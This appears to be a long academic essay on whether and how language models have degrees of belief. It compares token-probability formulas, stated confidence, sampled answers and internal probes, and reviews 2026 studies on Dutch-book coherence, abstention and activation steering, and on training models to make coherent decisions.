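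## Choosing criteria for attributing degrees of belief to a machine

In case B, we can assume that the observer has credences about many things, and ask only whether the 0.7 in her visual system is one of them. A language model, however, might not have any credences. Suppose we give a model the two reports about Gottlob, ask whether he lied, and find that it assigns a high probability to the answer "Yes". To tell whether the model is therefore confident that he lied, we need to know what makes a number a degree of belief, and philosophers disagree about that even for people.

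### What makes something a credence

Many theorists, following Ramsey and de Finetti, have identified credences with betting behaviour. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, object that the offer of a bet can change how confident you are. If a stranger in a car park offers to bet you that your car has gone, you will probably start to worry. Your response then shows how confident you are after hearing the offer, which may differ from how confident you were before.

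We can't avoid this problem with a language model, because the offer becomes part of the prompt from which the model computes its answer. The model also has nothing to lose, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They discuss a payment scheme that rewards people for reporting their credences honestly. If you announce a credence of *x*, you get 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. Someone whose credence is 0.7 can expect 79 cents from announcing 0.7 but only 75 cents from announcing 0.9. A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

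Other theories start from preferences in general. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among possible acts meet certain conditions, such as not being circular, we can represent her as maximising expected utility with exactly one set of credences. This doesn't require money, but it does require stable preferences. If a model recommends the train, then recommends the bus when we reword the question, we have no stable preference from which to infer its credences. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals, whose drives, such as feeding and fleeing, we can guess fairly safely.

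*Interpretationists* such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett require less. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes their view, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that others can interpret as rational in light of them. One of its examples is an artificial agent whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Such an agent is easy to interpret because we can compare what it writes with what it does. A model that only converses is harder to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that such a model has no clear distinction between acting and talking, so if it contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which assertion to treat as the belief.

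According to *functionalists*, a credence is any state that plays the role of a credence, which includes responding to evidence and combining with goals to produce choices. Neurons or computer chips could play this role equally well. A functionalist can accept that a system that never bets has credences. But she needs to know what happens inside the system, because a number that we merely calculate from its choices doesn't cause them.

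Eriksson and Hájek (2007) argue in *What are degrees of belief?* that accounts of degrees of belief in terms of betting and preference all fail. They conclude that "degree of belief" is a primitive concept, which we should use in our best theory of rational belief and decision without defining it in other terms. On this view, we would have to judge whether a machine has degrees of belief by asking whether a theory that includes them explains the machine better than one that doesn't, rather than by checking it against a fixed list of criteria.

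### Keeling and Street's three claims

Researchers often write that a model is, say, 75% confident of something. Keeling and Street argue that researchers generally mean this literally. They also argue that models plausibly have credences, though this is unproven, and that current methods may fail to track these credences even if they exist.

Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean their attributions of confidence literally, because they seem to be describing the model and back up their descriptions with measurements. Researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and not just in claims about which word comes next, so Keeling and Street reject the reading on which "confidence" is shorthand for the probabilities of tokens. They also reject the reading on which researchers mean only that we can get useful numbers out of the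 model. Researchers who meant only that should be satisfied once the numbers are *calibrated*, so that, for example, 80% of the claims with a probability of 0.8 are true. But many of them want models to be honest, and some warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. Their warning makes sense only if the model's own confidence might differ from the confidence it imitates.

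This is good evidence of what those researchers mean, but others mean something weaker. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) treat a model's credences as an ideal for comparison and explicitly don't assume that the model's actual state fits it. An engineer who only wants to know when to pass a question on to a stronger model doesn't need to take talk of credences literally either.

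Keeling and Street set aside what models write about their own confidence as evidence of credences, because models learn from human text and might write such things even without having credences. They find inference to the best explanation more promising. For instance, a model can move around a simulated environment with commands like "move left" and then describe the layout. It may be able to do this because it has degrees of confidence about where things are, but it might instead be relying on statistical patterns in language. We would need further evidence to prefer the explanation that it has credences.

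Some of that evidence could come from *probes*, separate programs that learn to predict from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true. Probes do better than chance, so the activity carries information about truth. Keeling and Street object that we could also predict truth from a model's desires, if it happened to want the things that are true. That is far-fetched. Their more serious objection is that a model might represent truth without representing degrees of confidence. This is easy to overlook because a probe usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, but that number may only measure the probe's uncertainty about an all-or-nothing representation in the model.

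Their doubts about methods begin with stated confidence. A model picks each token by a weighted lottery, so the figure it reports is only one of several that it might have reported. We could ask many times and look at the spread of answers, but the spread depends on settings that the user chooses. One of these is the *temperature*, T, which enters into the formula that turns the network's raw scores (x) into probabilities:

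pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T).

If only two answers are possible, sampling at temperature T raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. If "Yes" gets 0.8 and "No" 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the odds are 4 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds become 16 to 1, and "Yes" gets 0.94. At a temperature of 2 they become 2 to 1, and "Yes" gets 0.67. Another setting can exclude all but the most likely tokens, so that the same model answers "Yes" every time. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and excluding no tokens. They add that we would still have no account of why the frequencies of a model's answers should match its credences.

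The argument about chance is the weaker of these objections. Random error makes a single report less precise, but a kitchen scale that is sometimes off by a few grams is still good enough for weighing flour. We need to find out how large the errors are.

The demand for an account of the frequencies is harder to meet. If we could repeatedly erase a quiz player's memory and ask her the same question a hundred times, and she was 0.7 confident each time that the answer was Paris, she should say "Paris" every time, because that gives her the best chance of being right. We would then wrongly infer a credence of 1. Repeated answers show a model's credences only if it spreads its answers in proportion to its confidence. Matta and colleagues call this *sampling faithfulness*, and note that researchers usually assume it without saying so.

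### Building a credence from token probabilities

A language model will give "time" a probability close to 1 after "Once upon a", but this doesn't mean it treats any claim about the world as nearly certain. Credences apply to propositions, which are true or false, and a single token is usually neither. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, add that a token's probability is about how likely it is to come next in a text, not how strongly the model believes anything. A good predictor continuing a flat-earther's pamphlet should expect the word "flat". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, also reject the raw probability of a sentence as a measure of belief, because most models could give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. They instead look at confidence in a claim relative to its alternatives.

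Hofweber and colleagues try to build a credence from token probabilities by asking the model "Is it the case that p?" They add up the probabilities of all the ways to assent, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more", and call the total as(p). The total for all the ways to dissent is ds(p). The model's credence in p is then:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose we ask a model whether Gottlob lied, and it assigns a probability of 0.50 to "Yes", 0.06 to other ways of assenting and 0.14 to "No". The remaining 0.30 goes to replies like "As an AI, I can't comment on people's private lives". We divide the probability of assent by the total probability of assent or dissent, so the credence is 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80. Without this division, the model's non-answers would lower the credence to 0.56.

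Keeling and Street consider a very similar formula and reject it because it ignores replies like "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an attitude to the claim. In an extreme case, a model might give 0.04 to "Yes", 0.01 to "No" and 0.95 to "Unlikely". The formula would again give 0.80, even though the model would nearly always answer "Unlikely". But it isn't obvious how to account for such replies, for example how to combine a probability of 0.7 for "Yes" with one of 0.12 for "probably".

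Hofweber and colleagues exclude such words on purpose. We may want to test whether a model says "I'm certain" only when its credence is high, and we couldn't do so if the phrase had helped to determine the credence. That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't justify using the formula in the extreme case, where the result depends on only 5% of the probability. It would be safer not to use the formula when most of the probability goes to hedged replies.

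Keeling and Street also object that models give different probabilities when we rephrase a question, for instance from "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" to "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" The formula arbitrarily relies on one wording. We could average over several, but we would then need a principled way to choose them. Hofweber and colleagues limit the formula to what they call revealed belief, since it would give the wrong result for a model that had learned to lie. They also say that a stronger belief is harder to give up. Staffel's jar of marbles example shows that this is false in general, but the formula doesn't depend on it.

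They argue, too, that some models have no beliefs to measure. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant. If we train a model only to predict text, its internal states are defective when they lead to bad predictions, and it doesn't matter whether they are true. According to Hofweber and colleagues, such states aren't beliefs, even if they represent the world. States can acquire truth as their standard if human raters reward the model for truthful answers, if its trainers select texts for their truth, or if it is suitably connected to a camera. (They concede that raters can only reward what they take to be true.)

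Murray Shanahan makes a related argument that a bare language model can't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that evolution selected humans for reproduction, and we track the truth anyway because it helps. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this, since they allow that a model might represent the world accurately in order to predict text. But the comparison with evolution also raises a problem for them. If a human belief can be defective just because it is false, even though we evolved to reproduce, they need to explain why the same can't be true of a model trained to predict text. Until they do, the fact that a model has only learned to predict text is weak evidence that it has no credences.

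### Four conditions on an internal state

Herrmann and Levinstein suspect we can't reliably find a language model's beliefs from its behaviour alone. But we can read and alter every number inside the network, which we can't do with a brain. They therefore look for an internal state that marks claims as true or false, or assigns them some level of confidence. They propose four conditions this state should meet, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

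*Accuracy* requires the state to be mostly right about things the model ought to know. A graded state should have high values for truths and low values for falsehoods, as measured by a scoring rule like the one for payments above. We could also include claims that nobody could know, such as the claim that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, for which the value should presumably be about 0.5. But many other properties coincide with truth on the test questions, such as being believed by most Westerners. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were accurate on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had also trained the probes on other negated sentences.

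*Coherence* requires graded states to obey the laws of probability, at least roughly, and to stay the same when we rephrase a claim. We must also be able to read off a value for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". We can check coherence without knowing which claims are true, but states that aren't degrees of belief can also be coherent. Imagine a thousand consistent encyclopedias that each classify every claim as true or false. The share that classify a claim as true obeys the laws of probability exactly. A model's internal state that tracked this share would be coherent, although it might only represent what people write.

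*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading the state should work for every subject. For credences, a reading of 0.7 should also stand for the same confidence whether the subject is a city or a disease. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the internal pattern separating true from false sentences differed between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity partly because it makes a state useful to us. A mind could presumably store its confidence about different subjects in different ways, so if a state isn't uniform, the model may still have credences, but we will find them hard to measure.

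*Use* requires the model to rely on the state in producing its output. We can test this by changing the state and observing the output. If we alter the activity that seems to mark "umbrellas keep people dry" as true, the model should stop recommending an umbrella. To show that it uses a degree of confidence, we would have to make smaller changes. Raising the value for rain from 0.2 to 0.4 should affect a decision that depends on whether rain is at least 30% likely, but not one with a threshold of 60%.

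The use condition matters most to a functionalist, but it is also the hardest to test, because we often don't know a model's goals. True beliefs are as useful to a liar as to an honest speaker, but the two will say different things based on them.

### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test the interpretationist idea. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, made up of a request for a probability, two rating questions and 13 yes-or-no decisions. Some of the decisions were bets, and others specified how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other. For each case, they then inferred a single number between 0 and 1 from some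 of a model's answers and tried to predict the other answers from it.

This would prove little if a complicated enough formula could turn the number into any answer, so Smolin and Wilder required that the model always be more likely to act as if the claim were true when the number is higher. For highly capable models, the method ranked answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two numbers for each case did not detectably improve the results. For the most capable models, predictions also remained accurate for types of decision and subject areas that the researchers had not used to fit the method.

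They also checked how much predictive performance we lose by relying only on the model's stated probability. For the best models, this one answer gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. So chance doesn't make stated confidence useless, though Keeling and Street's argument might suggest it does. Weaker models did much worse, and they treated equivalent decisions differently, often requiring a higher probability before acting when the decision was framed as a bet.

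A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. A short program could store one number for each case and compare it with whatever threshold we specify. We could predict its decisions perfectly, but few people would say that it had beliefs. An interpretationist could reply that the program does only one thing, whereas we can also argue with a language model, give it new information and ask it about other topics. This reply is good as far as it goes, but the study tested only single choices about one uncertain fact. A functionalist would also want to know whether a state inside the model corresponds to the inferred number and causes the answers.

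It is also unclear what has the credence. Smolin and Wilder cite recent work by Chalmers, by Goldstein and Lederman, and by Beckmann and Butlin on whether a belief belongs to the trained model, to the model in a particular conversation, or to a persona that it adopts. To see how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times without giving a probability, then repeatedly asked for one after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So two conversations with the same model can involve different credences about the same facts, even if both start from the same prompt.

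### Four numbers for one claim

Suppose we ask a model whether Gottlob lied, and measure its confidence in four ways. The numbers are invented. Hofweber and colleagues' formula gives 0.80. When we ask for a probability, the model writes "95%". When we ask it a hundred times to think about why Gottlob was at the restaurant, 70 of its answers say that he lied about the trip. A probe gives 0.60.

| Measure | Result | What it records | What to check |
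|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.80 | How likely assent is, compared with dissent | Whether other wordings give the same result, and how much probability goes to hedged replies |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | The figure that the model writes | Whether the figure varies with the evidence and fits the model's decisions |
| Share of repeated samples | 0.70 | How often the answers agree | The temperature and other settings, and whether each single answer is itself unsure |
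| Internal probe | 0.60 | How strongly the internal activity indicates truth | Whether the probe works for negated sentences, and whether the model uses the activity |

We should first rule out that our settings produced the differences. If we had sampled one-word answers at a temperature of about 1.6, that alone could have turned 0.80 into 0.70. Here the model also reasoned before it answered, which may have led it to different conclusions on different runs. Perhaps it ended 70 runs certain that he lied and the other 30 certain that he didn't, in which case it wasn't 0.7 confident in any single run.

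The stated 95% may only reflect a habit of giving high figures. Matta and colleagues found that one reasoning model nearly always stated extreme confidence in its answers to factual questions. Its stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.559 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among 16 sampled answers scored 0.825. These results seem to conflict with Smolin and Wilder's praise for stated probabilities, but they used other models and tasks, and asked about uncertain events rather than answers the model had just given. We therefore have to check how reliable stated confidence is in the particular model.

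Someone who identifies credences with betting dispositions would look at which bets the model accepts. Suppose we offer it bets on the claim that Gottlob lied, and it accepts those that require a credence of 65% but not those that require 75%. This fits a credence of 70%. But if we instead tell it to warn Waltraud when the probability of a lie exceeds a given threshold, it might warn her when the threshold is 75% but not when it is 85%, which fits a credence of 80%. A betting theorist would choose 70%, while others could say that the model is just more cautious about bets than about warnings.

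An interpretationist would look for the credence that makes the best sense of everything the model does. If the model writes "95%" in many cases where it acts as if the probability were about 75%, she could say that its credence is 0.75, which is none of the four numbers, and that it overstates its confidence. Smolin and Wilder's method uses the stated probability to fix the scale, so it would put the credence nearer to 0.95 and imply that the model acts at the wrong thresholds. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so successful predictions can show which claims a model is more confident about without settling its exact credence.

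Coherence may help rule out some of the numbers. If we ask for the probability that Gottlob told the truth and the model writes "20%", its stated probabilities add up to 1.15. The formula might give 0.20 for his telling the truth, which fits the 0.80 it gave for his lying. The repeated samples always pass this test if we count each answer as either "lied" or "didn't lie", because the two counts, here 70 and 30, must add up to 100.

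Accuracy might favour the probe. For example, 60% of the claims to which the probe assigns 0.60 might be true, but only 70% of the claims for which the model's stated probability is 95%. But the experimenters trained the probe to predict the truth, so its accuracy may show only that it has learned to use information in the network well. Hofweber and colleagues point out that we can learn about wildlife from tracks in the snow, although the snow knows nothing about it.

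To test whether the model uses this information, we can alter the internal activity until the probe reads 0.90. If the yes-or-no probabilities, the stated figures and the warnings to Waltraud then all express more confidence, we have probably found a state that helps to produce them, and the probe may just measure it on a different scale. If nothing else changes, the 0.60 isn't the model's credence, however accurate the probe is. On Eriksson and Hájek's view, none of these tests defines a credence, so we would have to weigh all the results together.

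We might still find no single credence. To check, we could tell the model that the woman at the restaurant was a client. If all four numbers fall, and they also rise and fall together for other claims, we can reasonably treat them as imperfect measurements of one state, even if we can't determine its exact value. If the model keeps writing "95%" while its decisions and other answers change, the stated figure measures something else. If the four numbers vary independently, we have no good reason to pick one or to average them to 0.76. Each may still predict something, such as what the model will write or whether it will warn Waltraud, but none would be its degree of belief that Gottlob lied.

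## Checking whether a language model's confidence is coherent and guides what it does

Most theories of credence include the tests of coherence and use in some form, so whichever of the four numbers about Gottlob we prefer should pass them. Several teams ran such tests in 2026.

### Betting against a model

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, like the two tickets that cost $105 and paid $100. If a system gives 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain, we can sell it a $1 ticket on each for a total of $1.10, and it will get back exactly $1. If its probabilities added up to 0.9, we could buy both tickets from it instead, and it would again lose $0.10. Bruno de Finetti proved that, for a finite set of claims, probabilities allow a Dutch book if and only if they are incoherent. So we can measure incoherence by looking for the most profitable set of such bets, without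 waiting to see whether it rains.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) did this for 15 models in *Dutch Books for Language Models* and report the guaranteed profit per unit staked. In the rain example, we stake two tickets worth 1 each and gain 0.10, so the profit is 0.05 per unit. This is also the distance from coherence, because we would have to change at least one of the numbers by 0.05 or more to make them add up to 1 (for instance, by changing them to 0.55 and 0.45).

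The models saw a stock's returns over the past 60 trading days and had to predict the next day's. Andrews and Sarkar divided the possible returns into four ranges, from a large fall to a large rise, which can be combined into 14 events. They asked for the probability of each event in a separate session, so a model couldn't see its other answers. In one especially incoherent case, the answers were 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise, and 0.8167 for one or the other. The first two add up to only 0.7833. If each probability were the price of a ticket that paid 1 when the event happened, someone could buy the first two tickets, sell the third, and make about 0.033 whatever the stock did, or 0.011 per ticket.

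The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Mistral's figure means that, in a typical set of 14 answers, at least one would have to change by about 20 percentage points for the set to be coherent. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. Even the lowest figure is too large to come from rounding, which could produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

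Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. The model became significantly less coherent when they added an irrelevant note such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way". Coherence fell most when the note expressed optimism about the stock or gave a self-confessed amateur's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Irrelevant details could increase the profit tenfold. Relevant information didn't reliably help. A summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent, but a news headline about the company or instructions to count the past returns made them less coherent. The model was also less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days, even when the number of questions stayed the same.

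Averaging five answers to each question reduced the incoherence only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Chance therefore explains little of it, despite Keeling and Street's worry that a stated figure is only one of several a model might have given. In Broome's terms, the model seems to have a steady disposition to give numbers that don't fit together.

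The incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in a single prompt. The model may have a coherent view of the stock that gets distorted when it answers one question at a time. Or it may have had no such view and chosen each number to fit the ones it had already written. The models also ran at their default reasoning settings, so some may have worked through a question before answering. The results are therefore evidence about models' stated probabilities in general, but provide little evidence about fast confidence.

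### How much incoherence credences can survive

If incoherence ruled out credences, people wouldn't have any, because their judgements are incoherent too. People might even be less coherent than models. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a comparison by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 58.5% of people's judgements broke a rule of probability, compared with 18.8% of GPT-5's.

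No theory gives an agreed limit on incoherence, but we can compare the incoherence with the differences in confidence that we want to explain. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to one claim and 0.6 to another. If its answers are typically within 0.002 of a coherent set, as GPT-OSS-120B's were in the basic version of the task, we can take the difference seriously. If they are typically off by 0.2, a difference of 0.1 may mean nothing, although a difference between 0.9 and 0.2 probably still means something. The less coherent model's credences might then be too rough to justify two decimal places. As Jackson allows, people's credences can be fuzzy too.

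The cause of the incoherence also matters. Someone who misjudges a complicated combination of events may have perfectly good credences in the simple ones. It is harder to say this of a model whose answers stop fitting together because the user mentions coffee, since the note affects simple and complicated questions alike. (People aren't immune to this, as psychologists have long known that irrelevant numbers can influence their estimates.)

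Passing the test proves little by itself, since even a set of encyclopedias can be coherent. Andrews and Sarkar themselves caution that coherent answers may not correspond to a model's beliefs. We also need to know whether the numbers affect what the model does.

### Letting a model decline to answer

Kiani and Shadlen gave monkeys a safe option and watched when they took it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) adapted this idea for language models in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They used GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. Newer systems have since overtaken all four.

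They first gave each model 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers and no way to decline. They measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to the option it chose. These probabilities were far too high, so they used a separate set of questions to rescale them to roughly match how often the model was right. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly.

They then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its confidence from the first round predicted which ones. It was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%, and each additional 10 points of confidence made it about 12 points less likely to abstain. The researchers had measured confidence before offering the option to abstain, so the option couldn't have influenced the measurement.

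Kumaran and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o was only avoiding the kinds of questions that tend to be hard. They estimated each question's difficulty by having GPT-4o answer it 20 times with the options in different orders. They also recorded its topic and measured how easily they could find relevant text on Wikipedia. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as any of these. But confidence alone scored only 0.11 on a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, so much of the model's behaviour remained unexplained. GPT-4o also gained little by being selective. It declined more than half the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%.

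In another experiment, the prompt told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a certain threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. If a model's confidence guides its decisions as a credence should, the same level of confidence should lead it to answer when the threshold is low and abstain when it is high. The models roughly followed this pattern. Confidence and the threshold affected GPT-4o's decisions about equally, but the model was much too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained about half the time when the threshold was only 46%. For DeepSeek, the corresponding threshold was about 76%, close to the ideal 80%.

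### Why it matters that the models couldn't reason in words

If a model writes several paragraphs before it answers, its confidence may come from what it wrote, just as a person's may come from deliberation. To avoid this, Kumaran and colleagues asked for a single number in the main task and cut off every model except DeepSeek after three tokens. In a separate prompt, they asked each model to rate its earlier answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", with "NO REASONING OR EXPLANATION". So any process that produced the confidence, or compared it with a threshold, had to take place inside the network, as in case C.

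The three-token limit works a little like the deadline in the two-response method. An instruction alone is less reliable. DeepSeek wrote so much despite the instructions that the researchers had to allow it 5,000 tokens, so its results are weaker evidence about non-deliberative confidence. The comparison with human deadlines is also limited, because we know roughly what people need in order to deliberate, but there is no agreed account of what deliberation inside a forward pass would be.

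### Changing the confidence from inside

Confidence and abstention could be strongly correlated because something else causes both, so Kumaran and colleagues intervened on Gemma's internal activity. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and 25 on which it favoured one only slightly or not at all, and averaged the activity just before the response in each group. They then added the difference between the two averages to Gemma's activity on 500 new questions, or subtracted it.

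Without intervention, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. It abstained on 66.5% when the researchers subtracted the pattern at full strength, and on 7.0% when they added it. They estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% from a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence.

The intervention clearly changed behaviour, but it is less clear that it did so by changing confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions partly by how probable abstaining was, so the pattern may include a mere tendency to pick option 5. They built the pattern this way because such patterns usually work best in the context they come from. The 67% figure has a similar weakness. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than any of the real answers. A shift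 of probability from abstaining to answering is therefore almost the same as abstaining less, so it can't do much to explain why Gemma abstained less.

A stricter experiment would take the pattern from the first round of questions, when Gemma had no option to abstain. If adding that pattern still made Gemma abstain less, a readiness to pick option 5 couldn't explain the result. It would also help to test whether the pattern changed other behaviour that ought to depend on confidence, such as how much Gemma would bet on its answer.

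The experiment also shows that such confidence can be only loosely related to knowledge. At the setting that made Gemma most hesitant, it answered about a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the opposite setting, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. If it still answered all the questions from the first group, it got about 51% of the additional ones right, so the questions it had declined were only slightly harder for it than the ones it had answered.

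### When stated and internal confidence come apart

Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's rating of its own answer correlated only moderately with the probability of that answer, at about 0.3 to 0.4. The connection seems to be even weaker in most other models. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer eight sets of multiple-choice tasks and rate their confidence from 0 to 10, then compared each rating with the probability of the chosen option.

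The correlation between a model's stated confidence and its internal probabilities was 0.48 when both were averaged over whole tasks. Across individual answers, it averaged only 0.135, so one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. A model may therefore state higher confidence on tasks where its internal probabilities are higher, even though its stated confidence hardly distinguishes high-probability answers from low-probability ones.

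This need not mean that the model has two conflicting opinions. Suppose its internal probabilities for three answers are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, and it writes "9" every time. The correlation is then zero because the stated score never varies, even though the internal probabilities do. Zhang and colleagues found that similar patterns were common. They call stated confidence a "lossy channel" and report that it followed the internal probabilities more closely when models used more of the scale. Stated scores can still be useful. When the researchers took 16 answers to each question from a small OpenAI model, weighting the votes by stated confidence got 78.3% of questions right, compared with 73.1% for a simple majority.

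But the loss of detail can't explain everything. When Zhang and colleagues put criticism, praise or irrelevant text before the question, the stated scores went up and became a worse guide to the internal probabilities. So the stated score must depend partly on something else, such as the tone of the conversation. Asking the models to report their internal probabilities made no significant difference. The internal probabilities hardly changed when the models were asked for a score, which is reassuring because measuring confidence can change it, as the stranger's offer of a bet in the car park does.

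We might still hope to find a single credence behind both measures. Kumaran and colleagues could predict each of them from Gemma's internal activity just before it answered, and once they had used that activity, neither measure helped them predict the other any better. They suggest that both are partial readings of a richer internal state. If so, that state contains more than one number. In all four of their models, the stated rating and the probability each helped to predict abstention when the other was already known, even though the stated rating was the poorer guide to whether the answer was right. (They had dropped a fifth model because it hardly ever abstained.)

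The two measures may also concern slightly different questions. For example, the probability reflects how strongly the model favours option 2, while the rating reflects its confidence that its answer was right. Similarly, a student answering a history question can feel strongly drawn to option 2 while knowing that she is usually bad at history. But option 2 is correct if and only if her answer of "2" is correct, so she is incoherent if she is 0.9 confident of one and 0.5 confident of the other. We could also describe the models as having two credences that ought to match.

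That would be too hasty for the best models, because Smolin and Wilder could predict their answers about a case well from a single number. Most of the evidence of divergence comes from smaller or older models, so we may learn little from it about current ones. When a model's measures do diverge, "it is 80% confident" is incomplete unless we add which measure we used and what it helps to predict.

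### Training a model to act on its beliefs

Developers can try to make an incoherent model coherent. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) did this with six small Gemma and Qwen models in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They turned records from 20 public datasets into short descriptions, for example of a student who has failed all her courses, and asked each model for the probability of an event, such as the student dropping out. They took the average of five answers as the model's belief. In a fresh session, they gave the model the same description, told it how bad each mistake would be, and asked for a probability and a decision.

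The right decision depends on a threshold:

p* = cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act).

If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the threshold for offering support is 100/1,100, or about 0.09. A model that gives the student a 30% chance of dropping out should therefore offer support. If we swap the costs, the threshold rises to 0.91 and the same model should not offer it. The 30% should stay the same in both cases, because the costs are not evidence about the student.

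Before training, the models failed in both respects. When they answered without any written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. (Flipping a coin would give about a half.) Their probabilities also moved by 0.16 to 0.24 when the costs appeared, after allowing for random variation. Written reasoning reduced the contradictory decisions to between 5% and 8% for the three most capable models. So these models could apply a stated probability to a decision, but did it badly unless they wrote out the steps.

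Yamin and colleagues then trained the models to repeat their original probability and choose the action that followed from it. They didn't tell the models what had happened to the student, so the training rewarded consistency rather than accuracy. Even without written reasoning, the models' probabilities now moved by only 0.02 to 0.12, and their decisions improved on subjects they hadn't seen in training. The models did less well when the choice took an unfamiliar form, such as a bet when their training had included no bets or trades. In those cases, models that answered directly still went against their stated probability in 16% to 43% of decisions.

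Trained coherence can be more than a performance, since people learn to be coherent too. If a student stops committing the conjunction fallacy after a statistics course, we still think she has credences, and we may well think they have improved. A functionalist in particular can't object to where a state came from if it now plays the right functional role. And because the training used each model's own probabilities, it may have strengthened an existing connection between belief and action.

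However, training does make coherence weaker evidence of credences. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of models with credences would pass the test after this training, but so would 80% of models without them. A pass should then hardly change our minds, since it is only 1.125 times as likely if the model has credences. Before training, the figures might be 60% and 10%, and a pass would be six times as likely if the model had credences. Success on unfamiliar subjects and kinds of choice is more informative, because a model that had merely learned to copy a number and match a format should fail there. The results for new subjects support the view that models have credences more strongly than the results for new kinds of choice do.

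The same caution will apply to Dutch books if developers use the guaranteed profit as a training signal, as Andrews and Sarkar suggest they could. The absence of a guaranteed profit will then be weaker evidence about whether a model has credences than GPT-OSS-120B's low figure is now.

### Prompts, imitation and calibration

A prompt can create the confidence that an experimenter wants to measure. Jhang asked models for several estimates of a probability, sometimes with a weight for each. Asking for weights increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points, but using the weights to combine the estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points compared with ignoring them. The request itself therefore altered the estimates. Similarly, Gemma rarely abstained at most thresholds until Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 rewordings of the instruction and picked the one that worked best. Picking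 the best wording is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but it doesn't show what the model usually does. At a minimum, relevant evidence should change a model's confidence more than rewording the prompt does.

Imitation, which also worried Keeling and Street, is harder to rule out. A model could learn how confident people sound about different kinds of question without keeping track of its own reliability. We could test for this with questions that people find easy but the model often gets wrong. A model that imitates people should express high confidence on these, whereas one that tracks its own reliability should not. Kumaran and colleagues' results help here, because confidence still predicted abstention after they controlled for difficulty, which they estimated from a model's own record of answers. But imitation could account for much of what models write about their confidence,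 including the high scores that Zhang and colleagues often saw.

Calibration is also different from belief. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the first set of questions right, so if it had claimed to be 63.7% confident every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated on that set. Those claims would not have distinguished one question from another, and a program that stored only the average could have produced them. A gambler who is always too sure of his horse is badly calibrated but still has credences.

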